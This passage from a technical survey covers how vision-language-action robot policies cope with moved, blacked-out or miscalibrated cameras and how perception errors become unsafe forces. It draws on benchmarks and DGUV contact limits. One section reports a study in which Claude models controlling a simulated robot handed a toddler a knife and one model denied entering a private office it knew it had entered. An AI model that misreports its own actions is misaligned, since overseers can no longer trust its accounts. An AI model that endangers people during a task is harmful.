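Cosmos Policy was also more robust to a moved camera when it had a wrist view. In *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the released policy, which has a wrist camera, with a version they trained further on third-person images alone. When the camera was moved, the released policy's success rate fell from 98.5% to 79.5%, while the third-person version's fell from 93.2% to 26.0%.

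The version without a wrist camera also shows more clearly which camera movements reduce success. It succeeded in 61.3% of tasks when the camera turned in place by up to 10 degrees, 21.4% when the camera moved around the scene, and 7.5% when it moved back. The wrist camera hides most of this weakness in published scores, so *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* blanks the wrist image in both training and testing. Its scores are therefore not comparable with the usual LIBERO-Plus results.

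### Blacking out one view

Testers can measure how much a policy depends on each camera by blacking out that camera's image. Policies almost always failed when Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, but three policies with wrist cameras still scored 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% when only the third-person camera was blacked out.

Huang and colleagues tested Cosmos Policy with each camera's image blacked out in turn, on tasks in which the third-person camera had already moved. With both images, the policy succeeded in 80.5% of 1,200 rollouts. It succeeded in 66.6% with the third-person image black and in 0.2% with the wrist image black. Most of its score on these tasks therefore doesn't require the third-person camera.

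Huang and colleagues point out that the two results aren't equally informative. Success without an image shows that the policy didn't need it, but failure could mean either that the policy needed the information or that the black image disrupted it in some other way. Filling the third-person image with noise instead of black gave a similar result, 69.7%.

*LIBERO-VPro* applied the test to six policies on the ordinary LIBERO tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over several ways of replacing the missing view. The last three policies also learn to predict how the scene will change.

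| Policy | Both views | Wrist view only | Third-person view only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0 | 43.2 | 15.3 |
| π0 | 92.5 | 48.8 | 7.6 |
| π0.5 | 97.2 | 43.3 | 2.2 |
| FastWAM | 98.8 | 19.7 | 0.6 |
| LingBot-VA | 97.0 | 40.6 | 1.4 |
| LaWAM | 98.5 | 0.9 | 35.0 |

Five of the six policies do better with only the wrist view. LaWAM depends on the third-person view instead, even though it scores about the same as the others when given both views. Which view a policy depends on must therefore come partly from its design or training, not only from the tasks.

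The scores vary a lot between studies, which differ in their trained versions, tasks and replacement images. With the third-person view missing, π0.5 scored 43.3% here and 28.9% in the blackout test by Suh and colleagues, while Huang and colleagues cite a public version that scored 100%. But π0.5 did far worse without the wrist view in all three studies, scoring 2.2%, 13.1% and 0% respectively.

Results on real robots conflict on whether a policy can work without its third-person camera. *LIBERO-VPro* tested a Franka arm controlled by π0.5, which completed all 20 trials with working cameras. With the third-person camera blacked out, it failed all ten trials of a pick-and-place task and nine of ten trials of moving a box sideways. Suh and colleagues' WidowX arm, also controlled by π0.5, succeeded in nine of ten trials with the same fault. Where the wrist camera points at the start may explain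 some of the difference. If it already sees the object, it can guide the whole reach, but if it doesn't, the policy has to find the object with the third-person camera first.

### Two cameras as a backup

A second camera makes a robot more reliable only if the policy can work with either one. Suppose each camera fails in 1% of rollouts, independently of the other. If either camera is enough, the robot loses both in 0.01% of rollouts. If the policy needs both, failures affect 1.99% of rollouts, about twice as many as with a single camera. π0.5 scores 2.2% with only the third-person view, which suggests that it can rarely work without the wrist camera.

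Two working cameras can also give conflicting images, for example when something blocks one of them. *LIBERO-VPro* edited one view to contradict the other. π0.5 succeeded in 79.2% of rollouts when the views showed different numbers of objects, but only 56.8% when the target was missing from one view and 52.5% when the views showed it in different places. Conflicting positions do more harm than conflicting object counts because each image implies a different movement, whereas an extra object needn't affect the reach.

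On the real Franka arm, the testers hid the target from the third-person camera but not from the wrist camera. π0.5 succeeded in three of ten pick-and-place trials and none of the ten trials with the box. A robot that relied on whichever camera showed the target should have done better.

The robot's gripper may be the most important thing in the images. In simulation, covering the target object reduced π0.5's success rate only to 93.4%, averaged over different amounts and timings of covering, but covering the gripper and the areas around contact reduced it to 47.5%. Covering the gripper did the most harm in all six policies. This fits the evidence that policies memorize where objects usually are. The gripper's position changes throughout the movement, so memory can't replace seeing it as easily.

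### Faults in the wrist camera

A wrist camera is fixed to the arm, so a knocked tripod doesn't affect it, but a change to its mount causes errors. Suppose a policy has learned to close the gripper when the mug is in the middle of the wrist image. If someone refits the camera 4 centimetres to the side, the policy still brings the mug to the middle of the image, which leaves the gripper 4 centimetres off target. New images don't correct the error because they show the mug in the middle, just as they did in training.

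In *WARP-VLA*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) saw this on a real arm, where π0.5 approached the target but failed to centre it between the fingers. They also measured the effect in simulation by shifting the wrist camera 2, 4 or 6 centimetres. In half of the positions they tilted it as well, by 3, 6 or 9 degrees. The table gives the results in percent, each from 560 LIBERO rollouts.

| Policy | Original mount | 2 cm | 4 cm | 6 cm |
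|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 20.9 | 6.1 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1 | 86.1 | 26.1 | 11.8 |
| Spatial Forcing | 97.7 | 88.6 | 43.1 | 21.1 |
| GAM | 98.4 | 87.5 | 55.0 | 33.4 |
| KYC | 92.3 | 86.8 | 60.0 | 40.2 |
| AnyCamVLA | 97.1 | 93.6 | 73.8 | 49.5 |
| π0.5 with WARP-VLA | 98.2 | 95.5 | 80.5 | 58.8 |

π0.5 loses about 5 points with a shift of 2 centimetres and 74 points with a shift of 4. The width of the gripper could explain such a sudden drop. A gripper that opens 8 centimetres leaves 2 centimetres on either side of an object 4 centimetres wide, so it tolerates the first error but not the second.

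KYC adds the line of sight through each part of the image to the policy's input. It receives the wrist camera's pose at every step, computed from the arm's pose and the camera's mount. AnyCamVLA renders the picture the original camera would have taken. Both do much better than plain π0.5 at 4 and 6 centimetres, but about half of AnyCamVLA's rollouts still fail at 6 centimetres.

WARP-VLA instead corrects the image features, without using any information about where the camera is, and leaves the policy itself unchanged. Lee and colleagues re-rendered 2,000 demonstrations with ten new wrist-camera positions each, which gave them pairs of images showing the same moment from the original and the changed mount. They trained 15 small correction networks, called experts, to turn the features from the changed mount into those from the original. Thirteen cover different directions and distances of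 shift, and two cover tilt. Another network compares the current features with the average wrist features from the original mount to determine how the experts' outputs are blended.

The training positions cover the same range as the test positions, on the same 40 tasks, which partly explains the high LIBERO scores. On LIBERO-Plus, the lead over AnyCamVLA shrinks to 1.8 points (56.5% against 54.7%), averaged over the three shifts.

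Lee and colleagues used the correction from simulation on a real arm, with 3D-printed mounts and no further training of the experts. Over 450 trials with changed mounts, π0.5 succeeded in 36.7%, AnyCamVLA in 40.7% and WARP-VLA in 48.7%. The 12-point gain over π0.5 is too large to be chance, but shifting the camera by a few centimetres still lowered WARP-VLA's success rate by about 31 points from its original 80%. With large shifts, it also sometimes opened the gripper too early despite having found the object. Lee and colleagues think the camera may no longer have captured enough of the fingers to show whether they were holding anything.

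Smaller policies rely on the wrist view too. *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026) tested 49 trained models of policies including ACT and Diffusion Policy. Blanking the wrist camera lowered their performance by 56.2 percentage points on average. Displacing the target by 10 centimetres in the wrist view lowered it by 33.3 points.

### Training with hidden views

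A policy trained only on complete sets of images can learn to rely on one camera. View dropout hides a camera's image at random in some training samples, so the policy has to predict the right action from the remaining inputs.

*MV-UMI* (2025) combines a wrist view with a third-person view and hides parts of one or the other behind noise patches of varying size. The chance of doing so falls as training proceeds:

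*p* = *p*₀*e*^(−*λt*)

Here *p*₀ is the starting probability, *t* is the number of training steps and *λ* sets how fast the probability falls. If *p*₀ = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.0001, half of the samples have a hidden view at the start, 18% after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000. The network therefore learns from many incomplete views early on and mostly from complete ones later. It may then forget how to work with only one view, so a schedule that levels off above zero might be safer for a robot whose camera could fail.

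Clémente and colleagues measured the effect of dropout by removing it from an otherwise identical recipe. Their smallest policy lost 4.0 points on LIBERO-Plus without camera dropout and 1.0 point without proprioception dropout. Repeated training runs differed by about 0.4 points, so the benefit of camera dropout is real. Randomly altering the images helped much more, adding 13.0 points.

LIBERO-Plus never removes a view, however, so a 4-point gain there is little evidence of how a policy would handle a camera that goes dark. Suh and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained π0.5 with black images, which raised it from 22.0% to 94.0% when the third-person camera was black. Shikada and colleagues dropped the dominant input instead of a random one, but they dropped all the images together, so their method doesn't teach a policy to manage with one camera.

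Making the two views look different from each other doesn't have the same effect. *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* compared policies trained with the same random appearance changes in every view with policies trained with separate changes for each view. When the wrist camera was blank, performance dropped by about the same amount for both, with a difference of 1.0 point (plausible range −4.6 to 2.7).

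Dropout also can't supply information that only the missing camera captures. If only the third-person camera can see a mug behind a box, a policy that loses that camera has to guess where the mug is, however it was trained.

### From pixels to points in space

A depth camera records the distance to the surface at each pixel as well as its colour. Software can then work out where each pixel's surface is. For a pixel at (*u*, *v*) with depth *Z*, the position in the camera's coordinates is

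*p* = *Z* *K*⁻¹ (*u*, *v*, 1)ᵀ

where *K* again contains the focal length and image centre. If the focal length is 600 pixels and the mug is 120 pixels to the right of the centre at a depth of 1 metre, it is 120/600 × 1 metre = 20 centimetres to the right of the camera's axis. The conversion *q* = *Rp* + *τ* from the discussion of moved cameras then gives its position in the robot's coordinates. Doing this for every pixel produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the visible surfaces.

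For a wrist camera, the conversion has two steps:

*q* = *R*g(*R*ₘ*p* + *τ*ₘ) + *τ*g

The mount gives the mug's position relative to the gripper, and the joint readings give the gripper's orientation *R*g and position *τ*g. The software has to use joint readings taken at the same instant as the image. If the arm moves at 25 centimetres per second and the depth image is 40 milliseconds older than the readings, every point is off by 1 centimetre.

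In principle, point clouds make a policy less sensitive to camera movement and to changes in colour. If the third-person camera moves and the software knows its new pose, an object's coordinates stay the same, so the policy doesn't have to learn a new link between image and movement. Coordinates also contain no colour, so a red lamp or a patterned tablecloth doesn't change them. But a policy that receives only coordinates can't tell a red ball from a blue one, so many systems keep the colour image as well, and the policy may then still rely on colour.

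Changing the viewpoint still has some effect. A camera on the other side of the table captures the back of the mug, and one further away records fewer points on it. A network trained on point clouds from one camera may never have received points from the side with the handle.

*WARP-VLA* lists PointVLA, GeoVLA and Any3D-VLA among the VLA policies that add depth or point clouds. 3D Diffusion Policy also uses point clouds, but it is a much smaller network. Clémente and colleagues note that such compact policies rarely perform nearly as well as VLA policies, so even if depth helps a small network, it may not help a large one as much.

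### Calibration errors and bad depth

Unlike an ordinary VLA policy, a point-cloud policy relies on camera calibration, which can be wrong. An error of 1 degree in the camera's direction shifts the estimated position of a mug one metre away by 1.7 centimetres.

With a fixed camera, such an error may do no harm if it was the same during the demonstrations, because the policy learned its movements from points displaced by the same amount. It becomes a problem when it changes, for example after someone recalibrates the camera or moves it without recalibrating.

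An error in the camera's assumed position matters more for a wrist camera because the error turns with the hand. If the software places the camera 1 centimetre too far to one side of the hand, it places every point 1 centimetre too far to that side. After the hand turns 180 degrees, the error reverses direction, so a stationary mug appears to have moved 2 centimetres.

Depth measurements have errors of their own. Stereo cameras, a common type, compare the images from two lenses a distance *B* apart. An object at depth *Z* appears shifted between them by *d* = *fB*/*Z* pixels, where *f* is the focal length. An error of *δ* pixels in this shift leads to a depth error of about

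*Z*²*δ*/(*fB*)

With *f* = 600 pixels, *B* = 5 centimetres and *δ* = 0.25 pixels, the error is 0.75 millimetres at a distance of 30 centimetres, 8 millimetres at 1 metre and 33 millimetres at 2 metres. A third-person depth camera across the table may therefore be too imprecise for placing the gripper's fingers around a thin object, even with perfect calibration.

Stereo cameras can't get usable depth measurements from some materials. With a drinking glass, the camera may match the pattern of the table behind it, so the points lie on the table and the glass is missing from the point cloud. On shiny metal, the reflections differ between the two lenses, and the software may match the wrong pixels or find no match. A plain white surface has no detail to match unless the camera projects a pattern onto it, and strong sunlight can hide that pattern. Near the edge of an object, one lens sees parts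 of the background that the other doesn't, which leaves gaps around the outline that a gripper needs.

A mirrored tabletop like the one that confused VPP2 could also mislead a stereo camera. The reflected block appears in a consistent position to both lenses, so the software computes a second block below the table. If the software knows the table's height, it can delete any points below it, which a policy with only a flat image can't do. This rule doesn't remove the false points from an upright mirror, because they can appear above the table.

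### Depth estimated from ordinary images

A neural network can also estimate depth from a single colour image, with no special camera. It learns from many images how size, overlap and perspective relate to distance. A small mug nearby can look the same as a large one further away, so a single image doesn't fix the scale. The estimate is therefore better at showing which surfaces are nearer than at giving exact distances.

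In *Spatially Visual Perception for End-to-End Robotic Learning*, Davies, Yan and colleagues (2024) used depth estimates to make a robot arm less sensitive to camera exposure. The arm had a front camera and a wrist camera, and it ran Diffusion Policy, which is not a VLA policy. Depth Anything V2, a network trained on internet-scale data, produced a depth map for each image, and the policy received both the image and its depth map.

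A method called AugBlender also alters the colour images during training. It changes hue, saturation, brightness and similar properties, then usually blends the result with the original image. In about 16% of cases it skips the blending, so the policy sometimes receives a colour image far outside the normal range together with a depth map from the original image. This should teach the policy to use depth when the colours look wrong.

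The robot stacked coloured cups in a given order and picked up a small or a large block. Davies and colleagues recorded the demonstrations at an exposure setting of 120 and tested ten settings from 10 (nearly dark) to 170. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the ten settings, each with 20 to 50 trials.

| Training and input | Stack cups | Pick small block | Pick large block |
|---|---|---|---|
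| Colour only | 23 | 43 | 47 |
| Colour and depth | 26 | 72 | 76 |
| Colour with AugBlender | 40 | 68 | 66 |
| Colour with AugBlender, and depth | 88 | 82 | 83 |

(The paper prints 78 for picking the large block with colour and depth, but its ten scores average 76.)

Adding depth alone helped with the blocks but hardly at all with the cups, whose order depends on colour. At a setting of 40, the policy with colour and depth never stacked the cups, while the policy that also had AugBlender succeeded in 93% of trials. Both received a depth map from the same dark image, so the first policy probably had usable depth, but it had never had to act on depth when the colour image looked unfamiliar.

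At the lowest setting, the full method still picked up the large block in 61% of trials but never the small one. The depth map comes from the same image as the colours, so it can't help once the camera records almost nothing. Some of those successes with the large block may have come from memory. Davies and colleagues think the policies for the block tasks relied too much on the arm's pose, because the blocks' starting positions barely varied in the demonstrations.

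Some of the results are hard to explain. With colour input only, the robot picked up the large block in every trial at an exposure setting of 100, but in only 59% of trials at 120, the setting used for the demonstrations. The tests took place at different times of day, so the room's light may have changed as well. The paper gives the exposure settings in milliseconds, which is probably the wrong unit, because a camera that delivers 30 images a second can't have an exposure of 120 milliseconds. The order of the settings is probably still right.

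Later work has moved some of the geometry into training. Spatial Forcing trains a VLA policy's image features to match geometric features from another network, so the robot needs no depth map when it runs. GAM also builds geometric knowledge into the policy. In the wrist-camera test by Lee and colleagues, GAM succeeded in 55.0% of rollouts after a 4-centimetre shift, Spatial Forcing in 43.1% and π0.5 in 20.9%. The policies differ in other ways, so geometry may not account for the whole gap. The success rates of GAM and Spatial Forcing still fell by more than 40 percentage points, perhaps because a policy can represent the mug's shape and distance better without detecting that the camera has moved on the hand.

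## When a perception error becomes a dangerous movement

If a policy misjudges a distance by 4 centimetres, the gripper may stop harmlessly short of a mug or push into someone's hand.

### Wrong answers and wrong movements

Unlike a chatbot, most VLA policies can't report that an image is too blurred to read. OpenVLA's action tokens all stand for movements, and π0's action head turns random numbers into 50 actions whether the image is sharp or black. Either policy can output zero movement, but training makes this likely only in situations where the demonstrators kept still. OpenVLA's token probabilities may partly reflect its uncertainty, but the robot executes the chosen action however low its probability.

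A robot's action also takes effect at once, whereas a person usually reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it. OpenVLA outputs about six actions a second, too many for anyone to approve one by one. A supervisor with a stop button can intervene only after the movement has begun. If the supervisor takes one second to notice the problem and press the button, an arm moving at 25 centimetres per second will already have travelled 25 centimetres.

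Some movements can't be undone. If the gripper drifts left, the next action can bring it back, but no later action can restore a smashed glass or get coffee out of a laptop. In the theory of accumulating errors, the loss from one such irreversible action can be as large as the loss from failing the whole task.

Robots also act so often that rare errors add up. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, 100 of them are mistakes. Most would probably be harmless, but if one mistake in 1,000 did damage, the robot would break something or hurt someone every ten days.

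### How hard a 4-centimetre error presses

Many robot arms use a controller that makes the gripper behave as if a spring connected it to the commanded position. In free space, the spring pulls the gripper to where the policy wants it. If a table is in the way, the gripper stops at the surface while the commanded position lies below it, and the stretched spring presses the gripper down. The force is the stiffness *k* multiplied by the distance *x* between the two positions. For a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and a surface that is 4 centimetres nearer than the policy's commands imply,

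*F* = *kx* = 2,000 N/m × 0.04 m = 80 N

which is about the weight of 8 kilograms. The arm keeps pressing until the commanded position changes. If the policy commands another centimetre of descent because the image still seems to show a gap, the force rises by 20 N. A camera turned by 5 degrees can misplace an object a metre away by 9 centimetres, and an error of that size pointing into the surface would produce 180 N. A stiffer arm presses harder for the same error, unless a force limit stops it.

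For comparison, *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), published by DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists limits for contact between robots and people. The table shows its limits for clamping, in which the robot traps part of the body against something. The last column gives the position error that would reach the force limit at a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, assuming the body does not give way.

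| Part of the body | Force limit (N) | Pressure limit (N/cm²) | Error that reaches the force limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 110 | 3.3 cm |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | 5.5 cm |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110–130 | 6.5 cm |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190–300 | 7 cm |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 | 7 cm |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 180–190 | 8 cm |

The 80 N in the example exceeds the force limit for the face but is well below the one for a hand. The contact must also stay within the pressure limit, and pressure depends on the shape of whatever touches the skin. If a gripper finger presses on the back of a hand with an edge 3 centimetres long and 1 millimetre wide, the 80 N act on 0.3 square centimetres. The resulting pressure is 267 N/cm², which exceeds the limit of 190 to 200 N/cm² for that part of the body. A padded gripper pressing with the same force could stay within the limit.

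Contact within the limits can still hurt. The pressure limits come from an experiment in which 100 people reported when pressure began to hurt. Each limit is the third quartile of their answers, so about three quarters of the participants felt pain at or below that pressure. The force limits come from a review of 180 sources and are meant to prevent all but very slight injuries. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* gives swelling or a small bruise as examples of where injury begins.

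### Momentum

A moving arm can also hurt someone it doesn't trap. If a mass *m* moving at speed *v* hits a springy surface of stiffness *k*, the peak force is

*F* = *v*√(*mk*)

DGUV's measuring device simulates a hand with a spring of 75,000 N/m. If the moving part of the arm acts like a mass of 5 kilograms, the peak force is about 153 N at 0.25 metres per second and 306 N at 0.5 metres per second. For brief impacts on a hand, DGUV allows twice the clamping force, or 280 N, so only the slower impact meets the force limit. These figures assume that the hand can't move away, which would reduce the force.

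DGUV's set-up uses the same spring constant for the face, but the face has no higher force limit for brief impacts. Even the slower arm would therefore hit the face with more than twice the permitted 65 N. DGUV advises designing the workplace so that the robot can't reach anyone's head.

The current standard limits a robot's "reduced speed" mode to 0.25 metres per second, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The mode is a useful precaution, but it doesn't make every contact safe.

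### Where the limits apply

The same limits appear in ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 international specification for robots that work beside people. IBF Solutions reports that the specification's content has since moved into ISO 10218-2:2025, which has its own force and pressure limits and was recognised by the European Union as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026. A designer should take the binding numbers from that edition, because a revision can change them. More changes may follow. DGUV has submitted newer impact measurements to the standards committees, and *Collaborative Safety*, from the German standards body DIN, lists a separate standard on contact thresholds as in preparation since June 2025.

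The new rules are more lenient for weak robots. According to the trade magazine ELE Times, the limits are 10 kilograms, 250 millimetres per second and 50 N, so an arm that can press with 80 N doesn't qualify.

The first part of the standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers industrial settings and excludes household products as well as service robots in places open to the public. It would therefore not cover the kitchens in which researchers test many VLA policies.

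For industrial robots, testers following DGUV's guidance disregard any limit on force or speed that isn't a certified safety function and assume the worst case instead. A VLA policy's record of never pressing harder than 20 N in testing would not count towards compliance. This is sensible because the tests may not have included a greasy lens.

### Four ways a misperception does harm

A perception error can make the robot handle the wrong object. When Watanabe and colleagues trained π0.5 to choose between a red and a blue ball, it grasped reliably but picked the colour at random. This mistake is harmless with balls, but it could poison someone if the robot were choosing between a bottle of water and a bottle of drain cleaner. A force limit wouldn't prevent it, because every movement would be gentle.

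If a surface is nearer than the image features suggest, the arm presses into it, and if it is further away, the gripper may let go too early. A glass released 4 centimetres above a shelf lands at about 0.9 metres per second, which may be enough to crack it.

A person or obstacle may also be missing from the image, for example when a box hides someone's forearm from the camera. Imitation learning gives the policy no general rule to keep clear of people. The policy reproduces the demonstrators' paths, and demonstrations rarely include another person's arm in the way. Even touching the forearm may not change the policy's output. π0 receives joint angles but no force readings, so it can detect a collision only if the robot's arm visibly falls behind its commanded motion or its joints stop where they shouldn't.

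Finally, a grasp may fail without changing the policy's output. On a mirrored tabletop, VPP2 closed and lifted an empty gripper in almost every rollout. A nearly successful grasp is more dangerous than an empty one, because a cup held by its rim may slip only after the arm has carried it over a keyboard. After Lee and colleagues shifted the wrist camera, their policy sometimes made the opposite error and opened the gripper too soon.

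### Unsafe successes with clean cameras

Robots can move unsafely even when the camera image is clear, so measuring the effect of degraded images requires a baseline. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured one for 24 policies on the ordinary LIBERO tasks and 18 simulated kitchen tasks from RoboCasa-365. It left the tasks, images and success criteria unchanged and scored each recorded movement afterwards.

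The score has eight rules. Three limit contact forces to 200 N: between the arm and furniture, between the held object and furniture, and over all contacts. A fourth forbids moving any object other than the target by more than 5 millimetres. Three more limit how far a held object tilts in transit (15 degrees), how far it slips (2 centimetres), and how hard the joints work. The last forbids the arm from touching itself. Each rule applies only to tasks where it makes sense, so there is no tilt rule for putting a bottle in a wine rack, which requires tilting it.

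For each rule, software computes the smallest margin over the whole rollout:

*ρ* = minₜ (*τ* − *s*(*t*))

where *τ* is the limit and *s*(*t*) the measured value at time *t*. One moment below zero makes the rollout unsafe. To measure how bad the violation was, the software divides the overshoot by a fixed scale and caps the result at 1. A peak force of 300 N overshoots by 100 N, and with a scale of 200 N it scores 0.5. Moving a plate 8 millimetres overshoots by 3, and with a scale of 5 it scores 0.6. The rollout receives the worse of the two.

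The table gives some of the results as percentages. The third column covers all rollouts that broke a rule, and the last covers only those that also completed the task.

| Policy and benchmark | Success | Unsafe | Successful but unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 69.4 | 22.6 | 10.8 |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO | 94.2 | 28.0 | 24.0 |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 96.6 | 22.4 | 21.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO | 97.8 | 19.9 | 18.1 |
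| π0, RoboCasa-365 | 32.4 | 55.9 | 12.3 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa-365 | 42.3 | 48.8 | 19.8 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, RoboCasa-365 | 81.9 | 49.9 | 37.7 |

Each of the 15 policies with a LIBERO success rate above 90% broke a rule in 18% to 28% of rollouts. In the kitchens, 38% to 56% of the successful rollouts were unsafe, depending on the policy. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed almost twice as many kitchen tasks as π0.5 but was unsafe about as often.

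The standard limits count errors of very different severity as unsafe, from nudging a plate by 6 millimetres to slamming a bottle into a shelf with 500 N. Fan and colleagues therefore rescored the same rollouts with other limits. Under the most lenient set (500 N, 50 millimetres and 30 degrees, with a higher limit on joint effort), the average share of successful rollouts that were unsafe fell from 19.6% to 2.4% on LIBERO and from 45.9% to 19.0% in the kitchens. About two in five of the unsafe successes in the kitchens therefore exceeded even the lenient limits.

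The force limit is too high to protect a person, because a gripper could exceed the 140 N limit for a trapped hand by 59 N and still pass as safe. With the force limit lowered to 100 N, 37.2% of successful LIBERO rollouts and 71.1% of successful kitchen rollouts counted as unsafe. The scenes contain no people, so these figures reflect how hard the robots push objects and don't measure how often they would hurt someone.

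The violations also differ in how long they last. In a typical LIBERO rollout with excessive force, the force exceeded the limit for one control step, a twentieth of a second. In the kitchens, it did so for four steps. Objects that the robot had pushed aside stayed out of place for more than two seconds because nothing pushed them back. Very short force peaks partly result from how the simulator computes contacts, so Fan and colleagues also counted only forces that exceeded the limit for at least two steps. By that measure, the 15 policies were still unsafe in 10% to 22% of LIBERO rollouts.

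Some violations come from the tasks. For example, every policy broke a rule each time it successfully moved an object from a drawer to the counter. Other violations are avoidable, and Fan and colleagues reduced them by training π0.5 to prefer safe successes over unsafe ones that began from the same situation. On one LIBERO task group, this raised the average share of safe rollouts from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

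In a small test on a real SO-101 arm, 4 of 26 successful rollouts were judged unsafe from video, with only two of the rule families checked. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 34%.

### Good behaviour in text, mistakes in a simulated home

Safety training can fail if a model doesn't recognise the situation it has to respond to. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues tested this with five of Anthropic's Claude models in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026). They wrote six everyday scenarios and presented each as both a text question and a simulation in which the model controlled a robot.

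The models almost always behaved well in text, but with the simulated robot they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Perhaps the most dangerous error was Claude Haiku 5.5 bringing a toddler a knife, which happened in 30 of 100 simulations.

One failure in the study was dishonesty about a movement rather than a perception error, so a better camera wouldn't fix it. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, even though it knew or suspected that it had.

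The models tested were general-purpose models, not VLA policies, and the study didn't degrade their camera input. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the 30% figure doesn't estimate how often a household robot would do this. Still, the result suggests that testing a model's judgement in text isn't enough. A model that refuses a written request to give a child a knife can still hand one over if it misidentifies the knife or the child. Most VLA policies have even less protection, because their training on demonstrations doesn't teach them to refuse.

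### Safety under degraded images

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing how degraded images affect safety. The benchmark has 66 simulated scenarios with built-in hazards, such as hot cookware, fragile objects and narrow gaps between two robot arms. It lists 13 kinds of danger, five of them physical: too much force, heat or electricity, forbidden areas, two arms too close together, and steps in the wrong order. Four others come from the instruction and four from perception.

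The perception categories describe how an image can hide a hazard. Lighting or an unusual material may make the hazard hard to see. A changed viewpoint may make the policy misjudge where the hazard is. Something may block the view, or an attacker may place a printed patch in the image.

Lyu and colleagues score how close the robot comes to each hazard as well as whether it crosses the limit. Suppose the gripper must stay at least 5 centimetres from a hot pot, with a warning zone that extends to 8. At 6 centimetres the robot hasn't broken the rule, but it receives a safety penalty at every step, which increases as it gets closer. A separate measure counts the steps spent in a warning zone or beyond the limit. In one rollout, the robot lifted a pot successfully but spent 62% of the time too close to at least one hazard.

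The perception test changes the images in five levels while the simulated scene stays the same. V0 is unaltered, V1 changes the lighting, V2 adds changes in appearance, V3 adds a changed viewpoint or blocked view, and V4 adds an adversarial patch. π0.5, π0, OpenVLA-OFT, Diffusion Policy and ACT were run on ten of the scenarios.

Safety got worse as the images degraded, most clearly at V3 and V4. The safety cost began to rise before the rate of safe successes had fully collapsed, so a robot with a degraded view can still complete tasks while moving more dangerously. Ordinary rewording of the instruction did much less harm than degraded images, while rearranging the scene to add hazards and leave less room did the most.

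Lyu and colleagues show these results as curves without figures for each level, so the size of the effect is hard to state. The levels are also cumulative. At V3 a robot faces new lighting, new textures and a changed or blocked view all at once, so a poor result there can't be attributed to the viewpoint alone. V4 is an attack, so its results are weak evidence about the effects of a dirty lens or a bumped tripod.

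The benchmark gives exact overall results for four policies but doesn't break those results down by image level. The table shows the percentage of their rollouts with each of four outcomes.

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42 | 6 | 37 | 15 |
| RDT | 30 | 10 | 34 | 26 |
| Diffusion Policy | 24 | 10 | 34 | 32 |
| ACT | 20 | 12 | 31 | 37 |

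The better policies were also safer. About 29% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures broke a safety limit, compared with 54% of ACT's. Heat and electricity were the hardest hazards, with safe success rates of 35% for OpenVLA-OFT and 12% for ACT. A robot needs a good estimate of where a hot surface is to avoid it, so a degraded camera might do the most damage with these hazards.

### Evidence from physical robots

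Some of these movements also happen on real robots. Besides the four unsafe successes with clean images on the SO-101 arm, Suh and colleagues saw unintended contact in two of nine successful trials with a blacked-out camera. Guo and colleagues saw a bowl overturned after they disturbed the robot's actions directly.

All of these trials took place in laboratories, so they can't be used to estimate an injury rate. That would require accident reports and the number of hours robots spend near people. Those hours are likely to grow quickly. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that about 82,000 humanoid robots will ship in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024, although many of them may not run VLA policies.

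### Does a degraded policy simply stall?

A policy that can't interpret its images might hover or stop, in which case a bad camera would waste time but do little damage. Some evidence supports this. When the wrist camera's image was black, π0.5 usually failed without pressing hard on anything, and even ACT's failures in the hazard scenarios were safe almost half the time.

But robots often keep moving when they fail. Fan and colleagues found that 58% of failed rollouts broke a safety rule, compared with 22% of successful ones. They also checked how many of the safe failures were safe only because the robot never touched anything. There were none in 70 of the 81 combinations of policy and task group, and in the other 11 they made up at most 7.2% of safe failures.

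On the LIBERO tasks with varied objects, OpenVLA failed 61 of 200 rollouts, and 29 of those failures were unsafe, while none of its successes were. In 26 rollouts the arm collided with itself, so it was moving rather than stalled in mid-air.

Comparing failures with successes somewhat exaggerates the danger, because failed rollouts usually run longer and difficult tasks may produce both more failures and more collisions. The images were clean, so degraded camera input did not cause these failures.

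Whether a degraded image leads to dangerous movement depends on the fault. A frozen wrist-camera image led π0.5 to displace other objects eight times as often as a black image did. The rising safety cost in the benchmark by Lyu and colleagues is weaker evidence that the robot keeps moving rather than stalling, because a robot that stops beside a hot pot continues to accumulate cost.

Stopping isn't always safe either. If the arm in the earlier example stalls while pressing on someone's hand, the commanded position stays 4 centimetres below the surface and the arm keeps pressing with 80 N. DGUV therefore requires a way for a trapped person to get free, such as a switch that releases the arm's brakes.

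## Training policies to tolerate degraded images

One way to prevent such movements is to add degraded images to the training data. Developers pair an altered image with the movement from the original recording, so the network learns to output the same movement for both images. This makes sense only if the right movement is still the same and the altered image shows enough to work it out. If a black square hides the mug and the network is still trained to output the recorded reach, it can only learn to guess where mugs usually stand.

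### Altered scenes from a simulator

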